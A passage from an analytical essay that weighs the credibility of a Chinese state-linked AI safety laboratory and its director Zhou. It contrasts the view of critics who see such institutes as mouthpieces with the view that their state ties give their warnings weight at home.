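This silence has several possible explanations, and the public record would look much the same under each. Zhou may have been afraid to speak, since his post depends on the state and he was talking to a state-owned Shanghai news outlet during a conference that the president had just opened. He may also agree with the policy, or raise his objections in private, where the chair of a national standards group has better ways to be heard. Or the laboratory, as a technical institute, may consider policy none of its business. Staff of Western government institutes rarely attack their own ministers in public either, but they can resign and do so without much danger, and the laboratory's staff may not feel that they can.

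The silence limits the laboratory's usefulness to foreigners, who cannot rely on it to tell them when Chinese policy is failing. Chinese officials are sometimes franker. Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's technical centre publicly acknowledged gaps in China's testing, which shows that an insider can do so, at least when presenting the government's plan to fill them.

American critics go further and treat institutes like the laboratory as mouthpieces. According to The Washington Times (2025), the House investigators consider Chinese research institutions "deeply politicized" and subordinate to national goals, including military ones. On this view, dialogue with the laboratory gives Beijing a respectable scientific voice abroad and a look at foreign safety work, while foreigners hear only what the Party permits. Zhou's remarks about Chinese consistency fit this view well, but the laboratory's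 test results don't, because they reflected poorly on both Chinese and American models and a mouthpiece would have had little reason to publish them.

Alternatively, the laboratory's state ties may give its warnings weight at home. An official of the national planning agency quoted Zhou's AI-45° Law with approval, and the cybersecurity standards committee made Zhou chair of its AI safety group. Either seems unlikely to have happened if he had regularly embarrassed the government. These are signs of access, but there is less evidence of influence. No Chinese company appears to have adopted the laboratory's risk framework, and Elmgren and colleagues judged that frontier safety still came second to development and economic growth.

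The two readings are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest, because the discretion that makes Zhou sound like a spokesman abroad probably helps him get a hearing in Beijing. It makes sense for foreign scientists to trust the laboratory's staff more on some subjects than on others. The staff's account of Chinese policy is worth hearing mainly as a version of the official one, but their technical results deserve the same treatment as anyone else's. Where the laboratory has published its benchmarks, sceptics can rerun the tests.
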